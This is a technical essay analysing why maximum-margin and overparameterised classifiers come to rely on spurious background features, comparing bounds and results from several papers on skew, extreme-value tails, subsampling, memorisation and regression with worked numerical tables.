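The lower bound has less room for improvement, at least when the background feature is large. The table below compares the bounds with the exact reliance for four mirrored points, assuming c₁ is negligible. The exact reliance is (1 − κ)/(1 + κ), where κ is the skew ratio.

| κ | Lower bound, as printed | Lower bound, from the proof | Exact R, four points | Upper bound |
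|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For small κ, the proof's bound is almost exact. When c₁ is negligible, the bound is 1 − 2κ, and the true reliance of the four points is only about 2κ² higher. No theorem that covers these points could replace the 2 with a smaller number, so the remark about tightness understates how tight this part of the result is. The missing square makes the printed bound much weaker than the one in the proof. At κ = 0.1, the printed bound is less than half of the true value.

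The upper bound is informative only at the large-κ end of the table, where it guarantees that R is below 0.5 once κ is above 2/3. The proof's lower bound guarantees that R is above 0.5 once κ is below 1/4, while the printed version requires κ to be below 1/16. When κ is between 1/4 and 2/3, the bounds do not determine whether a reversal misclassifies the majority support vectors.

When the background feature is smaller, c₁ is no longer negligible and the lower bound weakens. For distances of 1 and 4, the bound is 0.49 at B = 10 and 0.29 at B = 2, although the true reliance is 0.6 in both cases. At B = 1, the bound is uninformative, and the true reliance is 0.5.

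Nagarajan and colleagues explain why a bound of this kind has to depend on B. If B is close to zero, there is effectively no spurious feature to use. If ‖v(S)‖ is close to zero, the invariant features already separate the data with a very large margin, so the classifier gains little from the background. The lower bound can be positive only if c₁ is below 1/2, which means B must exceed the distance from the invariant-only boundary to the nearest photograph. With four mirrored points, this is the same as B > m_maj, the condition under which reversing the background can cause a majority support vector to be misclassified.

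### Skew without reliance

Nagarajan and colleagues describe geometric and statistical skews as both sufficient and necessary for failure on easy-to-learn tasks. Statistical skew affects gradient descent that stops early, not the maximum-margin solution. For geometric skew, the upper bound supports the claim of necessity, since the classifier cannot put positive weight on the background when κ = 1. The lower bound supports sufficiency only for strong skews. A κ somewhat below 1 does not force the classifier to use the background.

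An example with two shape coordinates shows this. The cow on grass is at (1, 0) with background +B, the cow on sand is at (0, 1) with background −B, and the camels are their mirror images. One coordinate might measure the hump and the other the horns. Without the background, the first weight must be at least 1 for the cow on grass, and the second must be at least 1 for the cow on sand. So v(S) = (1, 1), with a norm of √2, while the minority alone requires a norm of 1. The skew ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

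Now let the classifier use the background. The first weight only has to be 1 − R, but the second has to be 1 + R, and the squared norm becomes

(1 − R)² + (1 + R)² + R²/B² = 2 + 2R² + R²/B².

This is smallest at R = 0 for every B. The upper bound allows a reliance of up to 0.41, but the classifier's actual reliance is 0.

This is because κ compares the minority with the whole dataset, not with the majority. It falls below 1 whenever the majority adds a requirement that the minority's weights don't already meet. Here each group needs a weight that doesn't help classify the other. Each group alone needs a norm of 1, so swapping the groups would give the same κ.

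The multipliers of the invariant-only problem, which measure how fast the minimum objective rises as each constraint is made stricter, determine the sign of R. A small positive R loosens the majority's constraints by R and tightens the minority's by R, while the background weight itself adds only R²/(2B²) to the objective. If the majority's multipliers have the larger total, a small positive R therefore lowers the objective, and reliance is positive. If the minority's total is larger, reliance is negative, and if the totals are equal, it is zero. This test assumes that the totals are unique, which can fail when there are ties, as in the original four-point data. The majority and minority totals are 1 and 0 in the two-distance example, and 1 and 1 in the example with two shape coordinates.

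An exact tie is a coincidence, and moving one of the points slightly would normally break it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) restates the result for a problem with one invariant and one spurious feature, and concludes that a linear classifier will have a non-zero dependence on the spurious feature when the sample and training are finite. But the dependence can be negative without any coincidence, even when the minority is easier to separate than the majority.

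For example, suppose two cows are on grass at (1, 1) and (1, −1), one cow is on sand at (0, 1.25), the camels mirror these points, and B = 2. Separating the majority alone requires a norm of 1, and separating the minority alone requires 0.8. The invariant-only weights for the whole set are (1.8, 0.8), with a norm of 1.97, so κ is 0.41. The multipliers sum to 1.8 for the majority and 2.08 for the minority, so reliance must be negative. Solving the full problem gives R = −0.30.

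This example also shows why the theorem requires ṽ as well as v. If κ replaced κ̃ in the proof's lower bound, the bound would be 0.15, wrongly implying positive reliance. The shortest weights for the minority alone, (0, 0.8), misclassify the cow at (1, −1). Correcting this requires the weights (0.8, 0.8), with a norm of 1.13, which raises κ̃ to 0.57 and makes the lower bound uninformative. Applying the theorem to the image data therefore depends heavily on the two norms being approximately equal there.

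### No condition on the distribution

Nagarajan and colleagues give no condition on the data distribution under which their lower bound is positive. Chaudhuri and colleagues also object that, without one, the theorem does not explain when a classifier will rely on the spurious feature.

The objection is fair, because knowing how often cows stand on grass and how much they vary in shape is not enough to determine κ. Finding κ requires drawing a training set and solving two maximum-margin problems, and it would be just as easy to solve the original problem and read off w_sp. The theorem is useful because it reduces the question to a comparison of two norms.

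Later results start from the distribution instead. Chaudhuri and colleagues place conditions on the tails of each group's distribution, while Puli and colleagues state their conditions in terms of the number of minority examples, the number of noise features and the size of B. The theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues can explain failures on real data only if a small minority requires a much smaller norm than the full training set. They suspect that it does because larger samples include rarer and harder examples, but leave the explanation to future work.

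## Why a small group leaves a wider gap

Nagarajan and colleagues measured norms on real images to show that a small minority needs a smaller norm than a full training set. They started with the MNIST handwritten digits from their earlier experiment. The random transformation in that experiment multiplies each digit's 784 pixel values by a random matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives 50,000 numbers. They computed maximum-margin classifiers for training sets of up to 6,400 digits and found that the norm grew with the size of the training set. The same happened with two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

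In an easy-to-learn task, the minority is a random sample of animals, so it should need about the same norm as any other training set of its size. The skew ratio κ is then roughly the norm at the minority's size divided by the norm at the full size. The norm can't fall as a training set grows, but if it stopped rising after the first few dozen images, there would be almost no skew.

Margins are not well defined for deep networks, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights move from their initial values before the network fits its training set. This distance also grew with the number of images, both for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. When the ResNet's learning rate decayed during training, the distance levelled off, which they attribute to the decay.

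The suspected rarer, harder examples are one possible reason for the growth in the norm, but norms can also grow when all examples are equally hard. If each of n examples lies at distance 1 along its own axis, separating them takes a weight of 1 on every axis, which gives a norm of √n. The measurements used 50,000 features and at most 6,400 digits, so some of the measured growth may arise this way.

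### The largest of n draws

Chaudhuri and colleagues worked out the first explanation using extreme value theory, the mathematics of the maxima and minima of random samples. Suppose each animal's shape is its group's centre plus a random deviation. In a group of n animals, the one nearest the boundary has the largest of n independent deviations towards it, so the width of the gap depends on how that maximum changes with n.

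The tail function U(n) is a useful guide to the largest of n draws. It is the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n, so on average one of n draws exceeds it. For a standard Gaussian, both U(n) and the expected maximum are √(2 ln n) to leading order. This gives 4.29 for 10,000 draws and 3.03 for 100, a gap of 1.26. The exact expected maxima are lower, at about 3.85 and 2.51, but the gap is similar, at 1.34.

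For n draws from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the expected maximum is 1 − 2/(n + 1), which is 0.9998 for 10,000 draws and 0.980 for 100. Both samples almost reach the end of the range, and the difference of about 0.02 between their expected maximums tends to zero as both samples grow.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem sorts these cases into types. Take the maximum of n draws, subtract a suitable number b_n and divide by another, a_n. If the result settles to a limiting distribution at all, that distribution has one of three forms:

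- The Gumbel type includes Gaussian and exponential distributions. Its limit has the cumulative distribution exp(−e^(−x)).
- The Weibull type has a finite upper end and includes uniform distributions. Its limit is exp(−(−x)^α) for negative x, where α describes how the density behaves near the end.
- The Fréchet type includes the Pareto distribution, whose extremes grow as a power of n.

Chaudhuri and colleagues analyse only the Gumbel and Weibull types. Their terminology is confusing. In the abstract, they attribute the problem to "heavy tails", but in the section on extreme value theory, they describe Gaussian tails as light and reserve "heavy" for the Fréchet type. The results they present under the heading of heavy tails nevertheless cover Gaussians.

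The gap depends on both the type of distribution and how the two groups grow. The next table gives the gap between the groups' largest deviations when the majority stays ten times as large as the minority. The Gaussian values are to leading order.

| Distribution | 1,000 and 100 | 100,000 and 10,000 | 10 million and 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −1 to 1 | 0.018 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
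| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

With a fixed mix of groups, the Gaussian gap also tends to zero, but too slowly to get close to it in any real dataset. The gap grows only if the minority becomes an ever smaller share of the data. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' Gaussian example, the majority has p examples and the minority has m = p^τ, with τ below 1, so the minority's share shrinks towards zero as p grows.

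### From extremes to a tilt

Chaudhuri and colleagues place the four groups as clouds of points centred at (±μ, ±B), where μ is the distance from a group's centre to the invariant-only boundary and B is the size of the background shift, as before. The clouds all have the same shape and spread equally in every direction, so the background varies around +B and −B instead of taking exactly two values. Each majority cloud contains p examples and each minority cloud m.

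For clouds in the plane, they prove that the maximum-margin classifier converges to the spurious classifier described earlier if the majority's extreme exceeds the minority's by at least 2B plus terms that vanish as the samples grow. It converges to the invariant classifier if the gap between the extremes becomes negligible compared with 2B. Two further theorems extend these results to more dimensions, where convergence to the invariant classifier also requires the gap to become negligible compared with μ.

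A rough calculation shows where the 2B comes from and what happens between the two cases. In a large sample, the convex hull of a round Gaussian cloud is close to a disc, so let the discs have radius r_maj for the majority and r_min for the minority. If the boundary tilts by an angle θ, the distances from it to the nearest cow in each group are

cow on grass: μ cos θ + B sin θ − r_maj

cow on sand: μ cos θ − B sin θ − r_min

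With no tilt, the cows on grass come closer, because their disc is larger. Tilting moves the boundary away from them and towards the cows on sand, and the two distances are equal when

sin θ = (r_maj − r_min)/(2B).

The boundary stops there, or at the angle of the spurious classifier, where tan θ = B/μ, if it reaches that angle first. Beyond that angle, the majority's distance would shrink. This is the same as the two-distance example, except that sample sizes now determine the distances.

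When r_maj − r_min is larger than 2B, the two distances can't be equal at any angle, so the minority never limits the margin. The theorem assumes this condition, but it is stricter than necessary, because the minority only has to leave the margin unaffected up to the spurious classifier's angle. In the disc picture, a gap of 2B²/√(μ² + B²) is enough.

### How large is the tilt?

"Converges to the spurious classifier" sounds like a complete failure, but the spurious classifier may use the background very little. The ratio of its spurious weight to its invariant weight is B/μ. For the theorem to apply, B can be at most half the gap between the extremes. For shape alone to separate the training data, μ must be larger than r_maj. So

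B/μ < (1 − r_min/r_maj)/2,

which is always less than one half.

The limit is slightly lower for the paper's Gaussian family. Chaudhuri and colleagues set μ to √(3 ln(p/δ)), where δ is a failure probability, and let B grow at the same rate. Their condition limits B/μ to (1 − √τ)/√6. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, τ is 1/2 and the spurious weight is at most 0.12 times the invariant weight, a tilt of under 7 degrees. Even as τ tends to zero, the ratio stays below 0.41.

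The maximum-margin classifier can tilt past this limit when B is too large for the theorem to apply, as the disc approximation shows for groups of 10,000 and 100. In the table, μ is √(3 ln 10,000), or about 5.26. The last column is the expected number of errors per million new minority photographs, which would be 0.07 for the invariant-only classifier.

| B | w_sp/w_inv, spurious classifier | w_sp/w_inv, maximum margin | Minority errors per million |
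|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

Only the B = 0.6 row has a gap of more than 2B. The tilt is largest when B is a little under 2, just before the minority points begin to constrain the classifier. At B = 2, the classifier makes about 90 times as many minority errors as the invariant-only classifier.

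But that is still fewer than one error in 100,000, whereas the ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group error of 40%. Errors are so rare here because the calculation requires shape alone to separate all 20,200 training photographs. If none of those photographs is on the wrong side of the boundary, new ones rarely will be either, even after the boundary tilts moderately. The theory explains why the minority does worse, but in this example it predicts error rates far below those of real networks.

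The terms that vanish in the limit are also large at ordinary sample sizes. In one dimension, the formulas Chaudhuri and colleagues give for these terms add up to about 1.7 for groups of 10,000 and 100 examples with δ = 0.1, which is more than the whole gap of 1.26. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at these sizes, however small B is.

The convergence result is also limited because it requires μ to grow with the sample size. A Gaussian is unbounded, so for any fixed μ, a large enough training set will contain a cow whose shape falls on the camel side. At μ = 4, this happens about once in 32,000 photographs. The result therefore applies to a series of tasks in which the classes move further apart as the samples grow, not to collecting more photographs of the same cows and camels.

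### Distances with a lower limit

The Gaussian model also conflicts with the first assumption of Nagarajan and colleagues, that shape always determines the label. Under that assumption, every animal is on the correct side of the invariant-only boundary, so its signed distance from the boundary can't be negative. If shape is Gaussian, that distance can be negative for any μ, even if it rarely is.

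*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* uses a simple model that satisfies the assumption. A cow's shape is a number drawn uniformly between γ and c, a camel's is drawn uniformly between −c and −γ, and the background is +1 or −1. The constant γ is the true margin, the smallest possible distance between an animal and the invariant-only boundary. In a simulation with γ = 0.1, the nearest minority example was much farther than γ from this boundary when the sample was small. As the sample grew, the distance fell to 0.1 and stayed there.

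In this model, the expected distance of the nearest of k cows is γ + (c − γ)/(k + 1). If c = 1 and each group's nearest animal is at its expected distance, the formula for four mirrored points gives the reliance R. The table compares γ = 0.1 with γ = 0 at the original ratio of nine cows on grass to one on sand.

| Cows on grass, cows on sand | R, γ = 0.1 | R, γ = 0 | Error on new cows on sand, γ = 0 |
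|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 5 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 7% |
| 450, 50 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.9% |
| 4,500, 500 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.09% |

When γ is 0.1, more data removes the reliance on the spurious feature, because both groups soon have a member close to the limit. Even the classifier trained on the smallest of these sets makes no test errors. It would misclassify a new cow on sand only if the cow's shape value were below 0.065, and no cow has a value that low.

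When γ is zero, R rises to 0.8 and stays there, although the distribution is still of the Weibull type. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the classifier converges to the invariant one in this case. The two results are consistent because R compares the background's contribution with the margin of the nearest training example, and that example keeps getting closer to the boundary. The ratio w_sp/w_inv, which equals (m_min − m_maj)/(2B), still tends to zero. The classifier still misclassifies the majority support vectors when their background is reversed, but they make up a shrinking fraction of all cows.

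R is therefore a good measure of what happens to support vectors but a poor predictor of error rates, which also depend on how many new animals are as close to the boundary as the support vectors.

In this one-dimensional model, the norm needed without the background is 1 divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest animal. It levels off at 10 when γ is 0.1 and grows in proportion to the sample size when γ is zero. The norm curve should keep rising if some images are arbitrarily close to the boundary, or if the sample is still too small for the norm to have reached its limit.

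### Why discarding data can help

If unequal sample sizes cause the tilt, making the samples equal should remove it. Subsampling does this by randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In the disc picture, all four discs then have radius r_min, and the best boundary uses only the invariant feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling gives a lower worst-group error than training on all the data if the majority's extreme exceeds the minority's by the required amount.

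The improvement from discarding data contradicts the usual expectation that more data gives a better classifier. A standard bound on the error of a classifier that makes no training errors is the error of the worst classifier that also makes none. Discarding data allows more classifiers to fit, so this bound can only get worse. But the maximum-margin classifier is a particular member of that set, and its position depends on the shapes of the two classes' convex hulls, which the discarded examples were making lopsided.

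Subsampling equalises the groups' extremes only on average. The largest of 100 Gaussian draws has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so two groups of 100 will usually have somewhat different extremes. This difference is equally likely to favour either group, and it is typically much smaller than the systematic gap of about 1.3 that it replaces.

A similar argument applies when one whole class is rare. The larger class extends farther towards the boundary, so the midpoint between the nearest examples moves towards the smaller class. In one dimension, with 10,000 and 100 Gaussian examples, it moves by half of 1.26, or about 0.63. Only the intercept is wrong here, not the direction of the weights. For Weibull-type distributions, Chaudhuri and colleagues show that subsampling may do no better than using all the data, and has some fixed chance of doing worse.

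They tested subsampling on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from other hair and there are far more blond women than blond men. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset in the ordinary way. For comparison, they froze the fine-tuned network and retrained only its last layer on a subsample with groups of equal size.

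They also repeated the comparison after reducing the last layer's input from 2,048 numbers per image to four. The four principal components they kept, which are the directions in which the original numbers vary most, accounted for about 99% of the variance.

| Dataset | Features | Worst-group accuracy, all data | Worst-group accuracy, balanced | Average accuracy, all data | Average accuracy, balanced |
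|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,048 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 4 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The gains are large for so little data. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a balanced subset has only 224 of the 4,795. But the frozen network had already been trained on all the images, so the experiment shows that a small balanced set is enough to retrain a last layer, not that it is enough to train a whole network.

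Chaudhuri and colleagues say the theory applies best in low to moderate dimensions, so the four-component results matter most for it. Subsampling helps about as much with four components as with all 2,048 features, so whatever it corrects is present in a space small enough for the theory to be relevant.

It is less clear that the mechanism in the theorems is the cause. For evidence about tails, Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted histograms of each group along the leading components and observed that the histograms do not look uniform. They did not measure the gap between the groups' extremes or compare it with the background shift. They also did not include a dataset with bounded tails, for which the theory predicts no benefit.

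Subsampling would also help if the last layer had not reached the maximum margin. Larger groups contribute more to the average loss, and before training has converged this can make a classifier use the background even if the groups' extremes do not differ. Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the phenomenon they describe might contribute to the success of subsampling.

### Groups that are not round, and more dimensions

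The theorems require every group to have the same distribution around its centre, with the same spread in all directions, but real groups can differ. For example, waterbirds on land could vary more than waterbirds on water. A small group that varies more could have examples as close to the boundary as those of a much larger group, and making the groups equal in size would not restore symmetry.

Differences in variance between directions also affect which features the classifier relies on. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the maximum-margin problem in coordinates where every direction has the same variance, and show that the original problem favours features with high variance. They argue that spurious features tend to have high variance. This preference can increase reliance on the background whatever the group sizes, an effect that is absent from the example with symmetric clouds.

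The disc picture also depends on having few dimensions. Chaudhuri and colleagues' proof needs the largest deviation to be nearly the same in every direction, so that each convex hull is close to a ball. For Gaussians, the proof's bound on the upward error is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions and shrinks only like 1/√(2 ln n), apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 points in four dimensions and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 7.6, around twice the expected maximum. The true variation may be much smaller, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the four-component experiment, let alone for 2,048 features.

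Work on rare classes suggests a replacement for the disc picture in high dimensions. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, study two Gaussian classes when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. On test data, the scores in each class follow a Gaussian curve. On training data, they follow the same curve, except that every score that would fall below the margin sits exactly at the margin.

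In a simulation with 10,000 examples and 4,000 features, 15% of the examples belonged to the smaller class, and more than half of that class's curve was cut off in this way. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a last layer on image features, film reviews and gene-activity data. In these cases, a large share of the training examples are support vectors, so the boundary does not depend on a few rare examples far from their group's centre. Many minority examples have a margin of 1 in training, although a new example like them would be misclassified.

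A small sample can also create a correlation where none exists. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a feature that is present in half of all examples, whatever their class. If the rare class has a single training example, the feature matches that class perfectly. With n examples, the chance that they all share the same value is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 16 for five examples and about 1 in 500 for ten. Any one irrelevant feature is therefore unlikely to match a group of ten by chance, but among thousands of them, several probably will.

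With thousands of features, a classifier can also use such coincidences to fit each minority example separately, without learning anything that applies to other examples. Subsampling does not remove these coincidences, since the smallest group stays the same size. It nevertheless works in overparameterised models too, as *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) notes for rare classes, but it ignores part of the data.

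## Fitting the minority one example at a time

A classifier can fit a minority photograph separately by putting weight on details that no other photograph shares, such as the exact arrangement of pixels in a patch of grass. This memorisation increases the norm of the weights. It also makes the number of photographs in each group matter, unlike in the four-point data.

Suppose each photograph has a noise part of length L, in a direction of its own that is perpendicular to everything else. Random noise comes close to this when it has far more dimensions than there are photographs. Let m_i be the margin that photograph i gets from shape and background alone. If m_i is below 1, the noise has to supply the missing 1 − m_i. That takes a weight of (1 − m_i)/L in the photograph's own direction, so the maximum-margin classifier minimises

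w_inv² + w_sp² + (1/L²) · Σ max(0, 1 − m_i)².

Without noise, every m_i had to be at least 1. Now a photograph's m_i can be less than 1, but each shortfall adds to a total penalty.

The next table applies this to the four-point data, with 90 majority and 10 minority photographs, all shapes at a distance of 1, and B = 2. A new photograph's noise is perpendicular to every direction the classifier has memorised, so only shape and background contribute to its margin.

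| L² | w_inv | Reliance R | Margin, new majority photograph | Margin, new minority photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.14 |

At L² = 100, the classifier fits all 100 training photographs with a margin of 1 but gets every new cow on sand wrong. Noise contributes 1.10 to the training margin of each minority photograph and 0.24 to that of each majority photograph. If each group had 50 photographs, the classifier would not rely on the background at any noise level.

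In this example, adding more data in the same group proportions fixes the problem. Only the ratio of the group sizes to L² matters, so 1,000 photographs at L² = 100 give the same weights as 100 photographs at L² = 10. A single weight on shape helps every minority photograph at once, while the classifier has to memorise photographs one by one. Even if the background feature is extremely large, shape outweighs background once there are more than about 22 minority photographs at L² = 100. The fix depends on shape being a perfectly clean signal.

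### When the invariant feature is noisy

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analysed a model in which it is not. Write y for the label, as before, and a for the sign of the background. Each example has three parts:

- an invariant feature, drawn from a Gaussian with mean y and variance σ²_core
- a spurious feature, drawn from a Gaussian with mean a and variance σ²_spu
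- N noise features, each with mean zero and variance σ²_noise/N, so that the noise part's squared length is about σ²_noise however large N is.

Their theorem has five conditions. The majority's share of the data is at least 1 − 1/2001, the minority has at least 100 examples, and the three variances satisfy

σ²_core ≥ 1, σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/600²,

where n_maj is the number of majority examples. Then, for large enough N, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability.

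The second half of the theorem is about a small model with no noise features, trained on a logistic loss that gives the minority extra weight. With a core variance of 1 and unlimited data, the model's worst-group error is below 1/4.

The proof compares the norms of two classifiers that fit the training set. When N is large, the noise parts of different examples are almost perpendicular, so a classifier's squared norm grows in proportion to the number of examples it memorises. A classifier that uses the spurious feature fits nearly all the majority examples without memorising them, so its squared norm is at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min/σ²_noise, where n_min is the number of minority examples.

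A classifier that uses the invariant feature has to memorise some examples from every group. With a core variance of 1, 16% of all examples have an invariant feature on the wrong side of zero, and others are on the right side but too close to it. The classifier's squared norm is therefore at least a constant multiple of n/σ²_noise, where n is the size of the whole training set. Since the majority is at least 2,000 times as large as the minority, the classifier that uses the spurious feature and memorises the minority has a smaller norm. The maximum-margin classifier's norm is smaller still, so it must put much more weight on the spurious feature than on the invariant one, and it misclassifies most new minority examples.

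With the proof's constants, a minority of 100 implies a majority of at least 200,000, and at that size the spurious feature's standard deviation can't exceed 0.06. The proof also requires noise vectors so close to perpendicular that N has to be of the order of n¹², or about 4 × 10⁶³ here, which no dataset or network comes near.

These numbers reflect the method of proof more than the effect. If we assume that the noise directions are exactly perpendicular, that the spurious feature has no variance and that n/L² is large, then minimising the formula above shows that the error on new minority examples exceeds 2/3 once the minority's share falls below about 7.5%, whereas the theorem requires a share of 0.05%.

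A more important limitation is that high minority error in this model doesn't require memorisation. Because the invariant feature is noisy, the background carries real information about the label, which breaks the first assumption of Nagarajan and colleagues. The classifier that minimises average error under the true distributions has no training set to memorise, but it still gets 54% of minority examples wrong when the core variance is 1, the minority's share is 10% and the background is perfectly clear. At the minority share used in the theorem, it gets more than 99% wrong. The theorem establishes that a small model with a reweighted loss can avoid this error, while a large model that fits every training example can't.

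### Measurements from 2020 and later

In the same paper, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues ran simulations with more realistic sizes. They drew 3,000 points, 90% of them from the majority, with a core variance of 100 and a spurious variance of 1. The core and spurious features each had 100 coordinates, so the noisy core coordinates together were about as informative as one coordinate with variance 1. The researchers trained logistic regression with a reweighted loss on varying numbers of random features, which are fixed random non-linear functions of the inputs. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for large models, which fitted every training point.

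For a 90% majority, the perpendicular-noise formula predicts 58%. The agreement may be partly luck, because random features mix the noise with the signal instead of keeping the two in separate directions.

How much larger models hurt the minority depended on two properties of the data. The first was the majority's share of the data. The harm grew with that share and disappeared when the groups were equal in size. The second was the ratio of core variance to spurious variance, which measures how informative the spurious feature is compared with the core feature. When this ratio was high, larger models did worse on the minority. When it was low, using the spurious feature does little to reduce memorisation, and larger models did no harm.

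Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also found this pattern in photographs. On the CelebA hair-colour task, they trained ResNets of different widths, again with a reweighted loss. Worst-group error was 25.6% for the best small network and rose above 60% for large ones, although average error fell. On Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random features computed from a pretrained network's output. The best worst-group error was 26.6% among models too small to fit the training set and 42.4% among models large enough to fit it.

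Subsampling, which restores the symmetry between groups in low dimensions, also worked for these large models. In the formula for perpendicular noise, memorising the minority after subsampling requires as large a weight norm as memorising the majority, so relying on the background no longer reduces the norm. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that subsampling gave large models low worst-group error, where reweighting the full data had failed. They describe a tension between using a large model and using all the data.

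All these comparisons use a reweighted loss, which is easy to overlook when people cite the paper as evidence that large models harm minority groups. Reweighting helps a small model but loses its effect once a model can fit every training example. With an unweighted loss, worst-group error in the paper was high at every model size, so a larger model could not make it much worse.

Later measurements fit this interpretation. Pham and colleagues (2021) varied model size across several architectures under ordinary training and found that larger models improved worst-group performance or did not harm it. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models on four image and text benchmarks. Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method for balancing the classes. Discarding data to balance the classes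 worked well on some datasets and poorly on others, depending on how the groups were distributed within each class. The 2020 results therefore don't establish a general rule about model size.

### Groups that disagree about the answer

The theoretical paper *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) concluded that a larger model always improves performance on the minority. This appears to directly contradict the 2020 theorem, but the paper's assumptions describe a different problem.

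In this regression task, the target is β₀ · x plus noise in the minority group and β₁ · x plus noise in the majority group. The inputs x have the same distribution in both groups, so the group can't be identified from the input. The same input has a different right answer in each group, unlike in the cows and camels example, where one rule based on shape is right for both groups. A model can therefore fit both groups in training only by memorising.

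Maity and colleagues fitted random-feature models by ordinary least squares, choosing the solution of smallest norm when several fit the data exactly. They split the minority's expected squared error into variance, which comes from noise in the targets, and bias, which includes a term for the difference between β₁ and β₀. They derived and plotted the exact limit of each term as the numbers of inputs, examples and random features grew together. With more random features than examples, both variance and bias fell or stayed level as the model grew, whatever the angle between β₀ and β₁.

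Their plots also show that subsampling generally reduced error on the minority group, with the largest reductions when the two groups' coefficients pointed in opposite directions. When the coefficients were similar, subsampling slightly increased this error for a very large model because it discarded useful examples.

Roy, Maity and colleagues (2025) dropped the word "always" in a revised version published under the same title. They conclude that, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, a larger model "either improves or does not harm" the minority. The 2022 paper already contained two exceptions to the original claim.

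One is plain linear regression with little noise in the targets. Suppose the groups agree completely, β₀ has length 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The limiting error is then 0.60 with two input features for every training example and 0.91 with ten. The larger model is only slightly better than predicting zero for every example, which gives an error of 1. Maity and colleagues take this as evidence that linear regression is a poor model of deep learning, since it ties the number of parameters to the number of input features.

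The other exception is classification. A larger random-feature classifier had a lower minority error when the angle between β₀ and β₁ was acute, but a higher one when the angle was obtuse, even though the majority's error fell. The paper leaves this unexplained. Since spurious correlations are mostly studied in classification, this weakens the paper as a counterexample to the 2020 results.

### Small samples act like a penalty

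*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) also studies regression, but its set-up is closer to the cows and camels example. Each input consists of d core coordinates and d spurious ones that are correlated with them. The target depends only on the core coordinates, plus noise. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious coordinates, Bombari and Mondelli replace an input's core part with one from an unrelated example and compute the covariance C between the model's prediction and the original target. In an image of a boat, this would keep the background but replace the boat with a random object, so any remaining link between the prediction and "boat" would come from the background.

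With no penalty on the weights and at least as many examples as features, C is zero on average. Least squares then recovers the true weights plus an error that depends only on the target noise, and that noise has nothing to do with the background. Adding a ridge penalty, λ times the squared norm, makes C positive. For large n and d, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is close to a fixed quantity that depends on the true weights, the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs, and an effective penalty τ, which solves

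1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ).

A simple case shows what this implies. Let every coordinate have variance 1, and let each spurious coordinate have correlation α with one core coordinate and none with the rest. Their formula then reduces to

C = α²τ/((1 + τ)² − α²).

When there are fewer examples than features, τ stays positive even as λ shrinks to zero, so a shortage of data acts like a penalty. The values below are for α = 0.8, the correlation between a label and a two-valued background that matches it 90% of the time.

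| Examples per feature, n/(2d) | Effective penalty τ | C | Spurious weight / core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.44 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| near 0 | very large | near 0 | near 0.80 |

Whether more features per example make things worse depends on the measure. The spurious feature's share of the model's weight keeps rising, but C falls again at the bottom of the table because all the weights shrink. Differences between measures may explain some of the disagreement about overparameterisation. The spurious weight never exceeds the core weight in the regression model, so the model doesn't reproduce the near-total failure of the classifiers above.

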